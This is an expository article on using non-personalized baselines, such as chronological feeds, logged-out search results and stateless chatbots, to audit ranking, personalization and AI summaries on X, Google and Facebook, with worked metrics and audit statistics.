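# Non-Personalized Baselines as a Check on AI-Mediated Information Access

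## What a baseline is and what it can be compared with

People now get much of their news and reference information through services that choose, order and sometimes rewrite it. Apps such as Facebook, TikTok and X fill their feeds with posts that a learned model selects. Google ranks web pages and often places an AI-written summary above them, and chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions directly. A baseline is a simpler way to get the same information, such as a feed in date order or the results page that a search engine shows to someone who has not logged in. Most baselines do not depend on who is asking. Some, like the date-ordered feed, still depend on the user's own choices but follow a rule simple enough to check by hand. A person can compare the baseline with the service's output to get some idea of what the service added, dropped or moved.

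The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces how social media feeds came to be ranked by algorithms in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Early Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from the accounts they had subscribed to. By 2010 Facebook was ordering its feed with EdgeRank, a hand-written formula that combined the user's closeness to the poster with the post's type and age. Machine learning later replaced it. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Instagram also switched to one, and reported that its users had been missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser had already named the main worry about personalization, that people might see only what a system predicts they will like and never learn what it left out.

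### The stages between a news item and its reader

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the city council has voted to close a library. The report first has to be in the pool, meaning everything the service could show. It stays out if the newspaper blocks the search engine's crawler or the platform deletes the post. Retrieval then cuts the pool to a set of candidates, and ranking puts them in order. Personalization changes either step based on data about the user. Finally, display determines how much of the report the reader sees: the full post, a headline with a link, or a sentence that a language model has written from it.

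X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so the middle steps are unusually visible there. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other covers posts from everyone else: a model turns the user's past likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, turns each post into a similar list, and fetches the posts that match best. The 2023 version of the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates for each request, about half of them from followed accounts, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* Filters drop duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and anything the user has already seen. A neural network then predicts how likely this user is to like, reply to, repost or click on each remaining post, or to block its author, and X combines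 the predictions into one score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight X gives to that action. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Using invented probabilities, a library report with a 2 percent chance of a reply, 5 percent of a repost and 20 percent of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A joke about the council, with chances of 0.5, 10 and 40 percent, scores about 0.37 and ranks below it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the report drops to 0.25 and the joke to about 0.33, so the order flips even though nothing about the readers has changed. Li and Gao describe the predictions as forecasting and the weights as a judgment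 by the platform, which seems right.

In this design, the user's history affects the search for candidates, the filters, and every prediction in the score. Personalization is therefore not a separate step that can be removed while leaving the rest of the ranking process unchanged.

In search, a language model can change which pages are retrieved as well as how the results are displayed. A Google search director explained on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's results pages, split a complex question into several smaller queries, retrieve results for each and combine them into one answer. The summary may therefore draw on pages that were never in the ordinary list of links. Google has also tested changes to the links themselves. In spring 2026 it confirmed a test of AI-generated changes to news headlines in ordinary results, which it called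 "small and narrow," as heise online reported in *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*. Google had described an experiment with headlines in Discover, its news feed for phones, in similar terms, and that experiment became a feature in about a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover*.

A chatbot combines all these stages into one reply. The reader doesn't see the candidates or their order, and earlier conversations may have shaped the answer.

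### What each baseline removes

Every baseline takes out some of these steps and keeps the rest.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Recommended posts from strangers; learned ranking | The user's choice of accounts; reposts; the larger share of frequent posters |
| Most-popular list | Data about the particular user | The clicks and reposts of everyone else |
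| Random draw from followed accounts | Learned ranking; the effect of timing | The user's choice of accounts; the larger share of frequent posters |
| Keyword or Boolean search (exact terms joined by AND, OR, NOT), newest first | Learned ranking; usually personalization | The pool; the searcher's choice of words |
| Logged-out results page | Account history | Ranking; location, as far as the internet address reveals it; any AI summary |
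| List of links without an AI summary | The summary | Ranking; personalization; possibly rewritten headlines |
| Stateless model (a chatbot's model with no memory, profile or earlier conversation) | What the service has stored about the user | The model's training; the wording of the question |

A chronological feed and a random draw from followed accounts both assume that people have agreed to see what they follow. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) base a regulatory scheme on this idea in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*. They divide what a platform can show into material the user has consented to, such as updates from friends and subscribed pages, and material the platform injects, such as ads and suggested posts. Their default baseline draws posts uniformly at random from the consented material.

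The top of a chronological feed depends on when the user happens to open the app. The random draw removes that dependence, but both baselines still favor accounts that post more often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed over whole periods of time, and in that model attention is strictly proportional to how much each followed account posts. Someone who follows a news agency that posts forty times a day and a neighbor who posts once will get, on average, forty items from the agency for every one from the neighbor.

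### Separating personalization, ranking and rewriting

Complaints about "the algorithm" often combine effects that need different comparisons. An investigator can isolate the effect of personalization by holding the query and the ranking system fixed and changing only the data about the user, for example by comparing logged-in with logged-out results, or a chatbot that has memory with the same model without it. Isolating the effect of ranking requires keeping the same pool of items and changing their order. For AI rewriting, the investigator keeps the retrieved sources the same and compares the results with and without the summary.

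Few products allow a comparison that changes only one component. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues confirmed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that X's ranked feed both adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reorders posts from those they do. Comparing it with the chronological feed therefore measures the combined effect of retrieval, ranking and personalization. Similarly, an AI Overview and the links beneath it can differ because Google retrieved different pages for each before the model began writing.

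Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues came closer to a clean separation in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017). They studied political searches on Twitter during one week of December 2015, when both American parties held presidential debates. They saved the top 20 results for each of 25 queries every ten minutes, without logging in and from a single block of internet addresses, to limit personalization. Over the same week, they collected an unranked stream of more than 8.2 million tweets containing the query words. They scored tweets between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic) by their posters' political leaning.

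Input bias is the plain average score of all the matching tweets, or what a user would expect to see in a random selection. Output bias gives more weight to results near the top of the page. It is the mean of the first result's score, the average score of the first two results, the average of the first three, and so on down the list. In a list of five, the top result carries about 46 percent of the weight and the bottom one 4 percent. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

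For the query "Jeb Bush," a Republican candidate, input bias was +0.09, slightly Democratic. The results page had a bias of −0.31, so ranking had shifted it by −0.40. The page for "Bernie Sanders" leaned much further, at +0.71, but 0.55 of that came from the tweets themselves and only 0.16 from ranking. Anyone who looked at the results pages alone would probably have suspected the ranking in the Sanders case, although it had a larger effect in the Bush case.

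Most-popular lists can be misleading baselines, even though they use no data about the reader. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same Jeb Bush tweets by number of retweets, they got a shift of −0.46, and by number of favorites, −0.34. Twitter's own ranking produced a shift of −0.40. An investigator who used either list as the baseline would have found hardly any gap and might have concluded that ranking did little.

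### When a difference counts as distortion

A gap between two feeds does not show that either of them is wrong. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as "deviation from a standard," and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. For example, a self-driving car that learned only from data gathered in Pittsburgh may have no bias relative to the statistics of driving there, even though it is biased relative to those of the whole United States. They argue that anyone who alleges harmful bias has to specify the standard. The same applies to distortion, which means a departure from a stated standard of what the user should have seen. A difference from the baseline is evidence of distortion, but establishing distortion also requires that standard.

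A baseline is a point of comparison and should not also be treated as the standard for a good feed. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), a simulation of social networks, labels the reverse-chronological feed "neutral" and measures other recommenders against it. Narayanan rejects the label because date order is also an algorithm, and chronological feeds have their own rich-get-richer effects and demographic biases. His argument is stronger, since a chronological feed gives more space to whoever posts more often. A ranker that placed a neighbor's single post above an agency's forty would depart from date order and might well serve the reader better.

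Cen and colleagues use the user's own baseline as the standard, but they let a platform show different posts so long as the two feeds would lead the user to similar decisions. They chose this baseline partly because American free-speech law makes a general rule about acceptable content hard to sustain, and partly because they think users should have more say over what they see. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a user who enjoys conspiracy theories has a baseline that contains them, so a platform that stays close to it will keep showing them.

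*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead counts a topic as amplified only if users who place little value on it systematically consume it. By that test, a ranker that shows gardening posts to gardeners does not amplify gardening, even if its order is far from chronological. It is hard to find out what users value, because clicks and viewing time record quick reactions that people may later regret.

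AI summaries need still other standards, the obvious one being fidelity to their sources. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, supplies a second: AI Overviews should help people get the gist of a complicated topic and give them a starting point for exploring links. Even a summary with no false sentences could fail the second standard if its readers don't go on to explore the links.

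### Readers, auditors and the conditions for a check

An individual reader wants a second look at one subject immediately and with little effort, while an auditor, who may be a researcher, a regulator or a journalist, wants to know what a service does across many users and queries. The same baseline can therefore suit one and not the other. Narayanan thinks a purely chronological feed is unrealistic for a mainstream platform because people follow far more than they can read. That makes the feed less suitable for everyday reading, but it hardly matters to an auditor, who can use a program to collect all of it. An auditor can also repeat a comparison enough times to average out the ordinary variation between refreshes, which a reader with one phone cannot do.

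Auditors still have to compare outputs even when a platform publishes its code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that a partial release would bring clarity, because the role of X's AI model Grok in choosing posts was unclear. The May 2026 release does describe a ranker based on Grok, but the trained model it includes is a miniature version, and outsiders lack the user histories that the full model uses.

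For either kind of user, a baseline works as a check only if it is available, independent of the system it checks, comparable with that system, and used. A feed can keep its name but stop providing the baseline by default. Social Media Today reported that in late 2025 X began ordering its "Following" tab by predicted engagement. Users could still choose date order in a setting, but it was no longer the default. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling, but that option need not be chronological.

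Independence is harder to secure, because a ranked feed can change whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and that these users kept following them after switching to date order. The date-ordered baseline therefore still partly reflected the influence of the ranking it was meant to check.

A baseline is comparable to a personalized output when both are for the same user, at the same moment and, as far as possible, from the same pool. Comparability can conflict with independence. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) audits X by having each account browse both the ranked and the chronological feed, so differences between users cannot explain a gap between the feeds. But what an account does in one feed may change X's model of its preferences, and therefore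 what it sees in the other. Separate accounts would avoid this, but the auditor would then have to show that the accounts were alike.

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed American X users in 2023 and found that 76 percent used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. Readers have to open a baseline to learn from it, although an auditor can learn from one that no ordinary user opens.

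## Measuring the gap between a feed and its baseline

An auditor will almost always find that a ranked feed differs from its baseline. The harder part is deciding how to measure the difference and when it is too large to be due to chance. Most researchers count shared items or compare how much of each feed is news, politics or abuse. Cen and colleagues go further and propose a formal test that a platform passes or fails.

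### Overlap, order and shares

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items). It ignores order, as *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI search, points out. Suppose the baseline shows posts A, B, C, D and E, the first ranked feed shows A, B, C, X and Y, and the second shows X, Y, A, B and C. Each feed has three posts in common with the baseline, out of seven different posts across the two lists, so both score about 0.43. But someone who stops after two posts sees two baseline posts in the first feed and none in the second.

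Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed, gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (a₁ + p·a₂ + p²·a₃ + …)

Here a₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same first item and 0 otherwise, a₂ is the fraction of the top two items that they share, and so on. The number p is the chance that a reader goes on from one item to the next. With p = 0.8, the feed that keeps A, B and C at the top scores 0.61 and the other scores 0.14. Lists of five items can score at most 0.67, because the remaining weight is for items further down.

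Auditors often report both measures, as *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) does for YouTube searches. But rank-biased overlap scores can change substantially depending on how the researcher treats items that a search engine rates equally (Corsi and Urbano, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, 2024).

Two feeds can also have few posts in common and still give the reader much the same information, for instance if they carry different newspapers' reports of the same council vote. Auditors who care about content therefore compare the share of each feed that a given kind of post makes up, by either subtraction or division. The choice can change which effect looks biggest. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of X's chronological feed, and their share of the ranked feed was 39.2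 percent higher in relative terms. Political posts made up 38.0 percent of the chronological feed, and their share of the ranked feed was 14.2 percent higher. In percentage points, however, political posts rose more, by about 5.4 compared with about 1.5 for toxic posts. A ratio is also undefined on any day when an account's baseline contains no toxic posts.

For this reason, *When Category Means Move* (2026) reports several measures separately. It compares the average engagement of content categories in a recommender's logs with the averages for randomly inserted items. If ranking raises every category's average by the same large amount, the absolute gap is large but the order of the categories stays the same. A manager could still use the logs to identify the ten best categories, but would be badly misled about how popular each one is.

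### The noise floor

Two runs that should return identical results often don't. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons: search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centers can be out of sync, and companies test changes on only some users. On Google in 2012, even an unrelated search made less than ten minutes earlier could change the next set of results.

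Their remedy is to run one account twice, at the same time and with the same settings. The difference between the two runs is the noise floor, and only larger differences count as an effect. In a week-long pilot on Google, two identically configured browsers received almost exactly the same links, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998. The order of the links was less stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88. Tau is the number of pairs of results in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.88 between a real user and a control account would therefore have been no evidence of personalization, although a Jaccard index of 0.88 would have been strong evidence.

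Sometimes there is too much noise to detect personalization. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) compared twin accounts on Amazon and found that their search results had a Jaccard index below 0.8 when sorted by "featured," so the researchers could not tell personalization from noise in those results.

Chatbots are noisier still. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) takes its noise floor from an experiment that repeated the same prompts 30 times within a day. The lists of recommended brands overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61. Even if memory had no effect, an auditor who compared one answer from a chatbot with memory to one from a stateless model could find that barely half the brands named in either answer appeared in both.

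### The audit step by step

Cen and colleagues build an allowance for chance into their audit. It compares the platform's filter, F, which uses both consented and injected material, with the baseline algorithm, B, which uses only consented material.

1. The auditor writes a set of n inputs. Each describes a user, with a history and a list of followed accounts, and none has to be a real person.
2. For each input, the platform runs F and B and returns two feeds of m posts. The auditor sees what comes out but not how either algorithm works, an arrangement known as black-box access.
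3. A random shuffle hides which feed is which.
4. The auditor chooses a family of statistical models to describe feeds. For each feed, the auditor then finds the parameter values that would have made those posts most likely. If the model covers only whether a post is news, the estimate is simply the share of news.
5. The auditor computes the gap between the two sets of estimates, θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, and compares it with a threshold.

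The platform fails on an input if

(θ̂₁ − θ̂₂)ᵀ I(θ̂₁) (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) > (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − α)

or if the same inequality holds with I(θ̂₂) in place of I(θ̂₁). A single failed input fails the whole audit.

The left side is a squared gap weighted by I, the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from a post drawn from such a feed. On the right, α is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept for each input, and r is the number of parameters. The chi-squared quantile, χ²ᵣ(1 − α), is the value that a sum of r squared standard normal variables exceeds with probability α. The factor 2/m appears because both estimates are uncertain. With one parameter, each has a variance of about 1/(m × I), so their difference has a variance of about 2/(m × I) when the feeds are alike.

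The rule tries both weightings, so swapping the two feeds cannot change the verdict. The shuffle matters because the test is based on the idea that an auditor should be unable to tell the feeds apart.

### Decision robustness and the theorem

Cen and colleagues compare two feeds by their effect on what people decide, which they think is the kind of similarity that matters most. Suppose the same person reads the ranked feed in one world and the baseline in an otherwise identical world, then faces the same choices in both, such as where to eat or whom to vote for. The filter is decision-robust if an observer who saw only the two sets of decisions could not confidently conclude that they came from different kinds of feed.

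The idea comes from *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020), which used it to compare feeds for two different users. A regulator might require, for example, that medical advice about COVID-19 be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning readers. Neither version of the audit observes anyone's decisions. The 2020 paper instead bases its test on the "most gullible user," a hypothetical reader who takes in everything the feed contains and brings no outside opinion to it. A stubborn or distracted reader would react less, so if the most gullible user would come away from both feeds with nearly the same beliefs, other readers should too.

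Under the theorem in the 2023 paper, the chance of failing an input when both feeds come from the same underlying model is at most α as the number of posts grows without limit. If the model has only one parameter, the test is also the most powerful unbiased test in that limit, meaning that no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate detects real differences more often. There is no such guarantee with several parameters, and the paper describes the result as approximate.

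The theorem assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from one distribution, and that the auditor's model family contains the distributions that produced both feeds. It limits only false alarms, and gives no bound on how large a difference the audit can miss in a feed of ordinary length.

### A worked example with news and conservative posts

With a single yes-or-no trait and a 5 percent error rate, the chi-squared quantile for one parameter is 3.84, so the threshold for a feed of 100 posts is 2/100 × 3.84, or about 0.077. For a trait with share q, the Fisher information is 1/(q(1 − q)).

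Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in each of their participants' feeds on X in 2023. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 percent in the ranked one. These are averages over hundreds of people, but suppose that they describe one user. The squared gap is 0.154², or 0.0237. Weighted by the baseline's Fisher information, it is

0.0237 / (0.267 × 0.733) ≈ 0.12

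and weighted by the ranked feed's, it is

0.0237 / (0.113 × 0.887) ≈ 0.24.

Both exceed 0.077, so the platform fails.

Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one. The larger of the two statistics is about 0.005, far below the threshold, so the platform passes. The platform would fail with a gap of that size if each feed had about 1,530 posts. Someone who reads 100 posts a day would read that many in a little over two weeks.

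A pass on 100 posts is therefore weak evidence that two feeds are close. With a baseline of 14.6 percent, a ranker could raise the share of conservative posts to 24 percent and still pass. But almost any ranker will fail if the sample is large enough, because the threshold shrinks toward zero as m grows. Gauthier and colleagues pooled about 268,500 posts from each kind of feed and could easily detect the gap in conservative posts. By choosing m, a regulator therefore decides how much distortion to tolerate.

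The threshold also depends on the number of synthetic users. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent across 100 users, the auditor has to set α at 0.0005 for each one. That raises the threshold to about 0.24, so the news gap, whose larger statistic is 0.237, would just pass. The platform would still fail if any of the other 99 users had a slightly wider gap.

### Cost to the platform and echo chambers

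A rule that held every feed close to a random draw from followed accounts could eliminate much of the profit from ranking, but Cen and colleagues argue that it need not. If revenue depends on a feed's average slant but not on how widely its posts are spread around that average, the platform can keep the average it prefers and add variety. The average is harder to estimate precisely from a more varied feed, so the feed's Fisher information falls, and the weighted gap falls with it. Cen and colleagues conclude that the audit can cost the platform nothing under certain conditions, and that it gives platforms a reason to avoid echo chambers.

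The simulations represented each post as a single number and used feeds of 30 posts, with α = 0.01. The baseline followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the ranked feed's mean was fixed at a value such as 0.5, slightly increasing its variance raised the pass rate.

The broader claim does not follow so easily. In the 2020 paper the platform produced both feeds, so it could add variety to both. The 2023 proof still adjusts both feeds, but by then one of them is a baseline that the platform is not supposed to change. The 2023 rule also weights the gap by the baseline's Fisher information. In the simulated setting, that version of the statistic is roughly

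μ² + (σ² − 1)²/2

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the ranked feed. Raising the variance above 1 makes this number larger. Variety helps a little near the baseline, as the simulations found, but a platform whose most profitable feed is far away cannot use it to buy a pass.

The same weighting weakens the argument about echo chambers. If someone's followed accounts offer an opposing view in 2 posts out of 100, a ranker could raise that number to 5 and pass the 5 percent test for a single trait, but at 6 it would fail, with a statistic of about 0.08. A platform has less room to broaden a feed when the baseline is more one-sided. The audit may well discourage a platform from narrowing a varied feed, but it also protects echo chambers that users have built for themselves.

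### What the verdict leaves out

When a feed fails the audit, the auditor still has to show that the difference does harm. The rule squares the gap, so a ranker that added 15 points of news would fail just as the one that removed 15 did. A ranked feed with the same share of false posts as its baseline passes on that trait, however large the share.

The result also depends on which traits the auditor includes in the model. A test on the share of news would not detect a ranker that replaced careful outlets with careless ones. It would also miss one that moved every news post to the bottom of the 100, because the model treats a feed as a collection of draws and ignores their order. Rank-biased overlap would detect that change, so it is worth reporting alongside the formal test.

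Real posts are rarely independent, either. On election night, one news post tends to follow another. Suppose a ranker serves posts in runs of five that are all news or all something else, while the baseline stays random and both contain the same share of news in the long run. The 100 ranked posts then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 percent to 25 percent or more. An auditor can check for this by applying the test to two ranked feeds from a matched pair of synthetic users. If the test flags such pairs much more often than α allows, the noise floor measured from them is a better guide than the theoretical threshold.

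The most serious weakness is that the platform supplies the baseline. Cen and colleagues assume access to the baseline and consider this a small extra burden for a company that already provides access to the feed. But a company that controls the baseline can narrow the gap by making it more like the feed. After X stopped showing its "Following" tab in date order by default, an audit that used the tab as its baseline would have compared one ranked feed with another, and the platform's chances of passing would probably have improved without any change to "For You." An auditor can guard against this by obtaining the list of followed accounts and their posts, and drawing the random baseline independently.

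Access to F is a further obstacle. The audit requires running the live algorithm on invented users, which the platform must agree to or be compelled to allow. Outside researchers cannot do this, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* explains. They can only open accounts, use them and record what arrives. But a platform can run the test on itself at any time. Cen and colleagues note that the platform can check with certainty whether it passes on a given set of inputs, so an auditor would be wise to keep the inputs secret until the day of the audit.

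## Control groups kept by the platforms

A platform can also compare its ranked feed with a baseline by experimenting on its own users. It keeps a randomly chosen group of accounts, called the control group or holdout, on a simpler feed and leaves the rest on the ranked one. Because the choice is random, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics and interest in news. Any later difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the feed.

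People who choose a chronological feed can't serve as a control group, since they may differ from other users in what they follow and how they read. Outside researchers can pay volunteers to switch feeds, but many volunteers have already spent years with the ranked one. A platform can assign an account to either feed when the user signs up and keep it there for years. It also records which posts reach each screen and how much each feed earns.

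Size is another advantage. Suppose that 1 percent of users see a certain party's posts on a given day. In a group of 2,500 people, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of its value. In a group of 1.9 million, it moves the figure by less than 0.01 points, so the company can detect quite small effects.

### Twitter's control group

Twitter, now X, had a group of about that size. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company set it up in June 2016, the year it introduced its ranked feed. Twitter randomly assigned 1 percent of accounts worldwide to a reverse-chronological feed and 4 percent to a comparison group that used the ranked feed like everyone else. It also randomly assigned new accounts, and all assignments were permanent. In 2020 the control group included nearly two million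 daily active accounts.

Control users saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first, along with ads. The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets liked by someone they did follow. Twitter did not train its ranking models on the control group's data, but it did use that data to evaluate them. The baseline covered only the home feed. Control users still received personalized search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow, so Twitter's recommendations may have influenced even their chronological feeds.

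Ranking also influenced the control group indirectly. When users on the ranked feed retweeted something the ranker had shown them, the retweet also went to their followers in the control group. Huszár and colleagues expect such effects to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the influence of ranking. The study also counted some people as users of the ranked feed even though they had switched their phone app to show the latest tweets first.

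### The amplification ratio

Huszár and colleagues measure the reach of a set of tweets, meaning the number of people who see at least one of them in a day. A tweet counts as seen if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. They then define amplification as

a = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the tweets' reach in the comparison group, which has the ranked feed, and C is their reach in the control group. The factor of 4 is there because the comparison group is four times as large. The added constants keep the fraction defined on days when nobody in the control group sees the tweets.

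Suppose that 10,000 control users and 60,000 users of the ranked feed see a tweet from some party on the same day. The fraction is 60,001/40,004, or about 1.5, so the amplification is 50 percent. Someone with the ranked feed was 50 percent more likely to see a tweet from the party that day. An amplification of 0 percent means equal reach, and 100 percent means double the reach.

The constants distort the result when audiences are tiny. If 10 control users and 40 users of the ranked feed see a legislator, the legislator has equal reach in both groups, but the formula gives 41/44 − 1, or about −7 percent.

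The ratio is based on how many people see a party's posts, regardless of how many posts each person sees. A ranker could widen a party's audience while showing its regular readers fewer of its posts, and the ratio would still go up. It therefore can't replace a comparison of how much of each feed the party's posts fill.

Huszár and colleagues calculate the ratio for each politician separately (individual amplification) and for all of a party's tweets together (group amplification). The results can disagree because politicians share audiences. Imagine a party with two legislators, and two groups of users of equal size. Each legislator reaches 100 people in the chronological group and 200 in the ranked group, so each has an individual amplification of 100 percent. The party's figure depends on whether they reach the same people:

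| Chronological audiences | Ranked audiences | Party's reach | Group amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | The same 200 people | 100 → 200 | 100% |
| The same 100 people | 200 different people each | 100 → 400 | 300% |
| 100 different people each | The same 200 people | 200 → 200 | 0% |

### Results for parties and news outlets

The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. All the major parties reached more people through the ranked feed, and some reached three times as many. Huszár and colleagues also compared the largest mainstream party of the left in each country with its rival on the right. The right had significantly higher group amplification in six of the seven countries, and the difference in Germany was not significant. The gap was widest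 in Canada, where amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference.

Among individual politicians, however, party did not predict amplification. Ranking gave some politicians five times the reach they had in the chronological timeline and reduced the reach of others. The two findings are compatible, as the table shows, because ranking could have shown the right-wing parties' tweets to more distinct people without giving the typical right-wing politician a larger boost. The study is therefore not proof that Twitter favored individual conservative politicians.

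Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country, which is evidence against a common belief that ranking favors the extremes. It also did not consistently favor governing parties or opposition parties.

Huszár and colleagues found that the pattern of amplification for American news outlets depended on whether they used political bias ratings from AllSides or Ad Fontes Media. They applied the AllSides ratings to more than 100 million tweets with links to news articles and found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification differed little among most categories. The main exception was the partisan left, at only 10.5 percent.

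Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right gained more. Parties may use Twitter differently, and a ranker that predicts likes and replies could reward one style over another without using any information about ideology. A control group can show that ranking as a whole caused a gap, but finding which part of the ranker was responsible would require experiments that change one part at a time.

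### Meta's experiment in the 2020 election

Reach does not measure whether a feed changes its readers' opinions. Meta and 17 outside academics studied that question on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues published a comparison of the default and chronological feeds in *Science* in 2023. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

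Meta recruited participants in August 2020 with invitations at the top of their feeds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). They agreed to answer five surveys and share records of their activity on the platform. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen part of the sample saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked feed.

The changes in content come from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, a summary from one co-author's university. The last column shows the result of applying each change to the average share.

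| Content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | about 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | about 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | about 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | about 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | about 1.8% |
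| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

Facebook's ranking thus appears to have shown users less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content. A regulator who used the chronological feed as the standard would have pushed Facebook toward less incivility but more misinformation. The chronological feed also contained less content from politically like-minded sources (48.1 percent, compared with 53.7 percent) and slightly less from sources on the other side politically (18.7 percent, compared with 20.7 percent). Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up the difference.

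People used the platforms less without ranking. Participants were unusually heavy users. Those with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, which is about 21 percent less time than the ranked group. Some of that time went to competitors, since Iyer reports that people who were switched to the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

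After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in how extreme their views on issues were, how much they disliked the other party, what they knew about politics, or whether they said they had voted.

### What the null results rule out

The experiment is good evidence that switching an American adult to a chronological feed for three months during a presidential campaign does little to change that person's political attitudes. It is weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect. The researchers warned that three months might be too short and that results might differ in other countries. They also noted that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could influence what those friends posted and shared.

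Most participants had also used a ranked feed before the experiment began, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts it led people to follow may prolong its effects. Twitter's control group avoided much of this problem because its members had never had a ranked home feed. The group would have suited a study of attitudes well, but Huszár and colleagues used it only to measure exposure.

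Even a lifelong control group can't show how ranking changes what people write. The political scientist Kevin Munger criticizes the Meta experiments for measuring only effects on individual users, a habit he traces to research on broadcasting. He points out that media companies and other posters respond to the numbers platforms give them. If newspapers write angrier headlines because ranking rewards them, those headlines appear in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds won't detect the change.

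In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham, who previously worked at Facebook and Twitter, compares the results of such experiments with the effect of social media as a whole. He calculates that the project's feed experiments changed dislike of the other party by less than 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Over forty years, that dislike has grown by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide. He thinks the total effect is likely 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure, because they changed one person's feed for a short time and left everyone else's alone. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, or about half of the national rise, so the experiments don't rule out a large effect. Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise, since the rise began about 20 years before social media existed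 and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. His multiplier is a rough guess, but he seems right that a null result for individuals only loosely limits how large the effect on a country could be.

### Meta's changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The 2023 paper did not report these changes.

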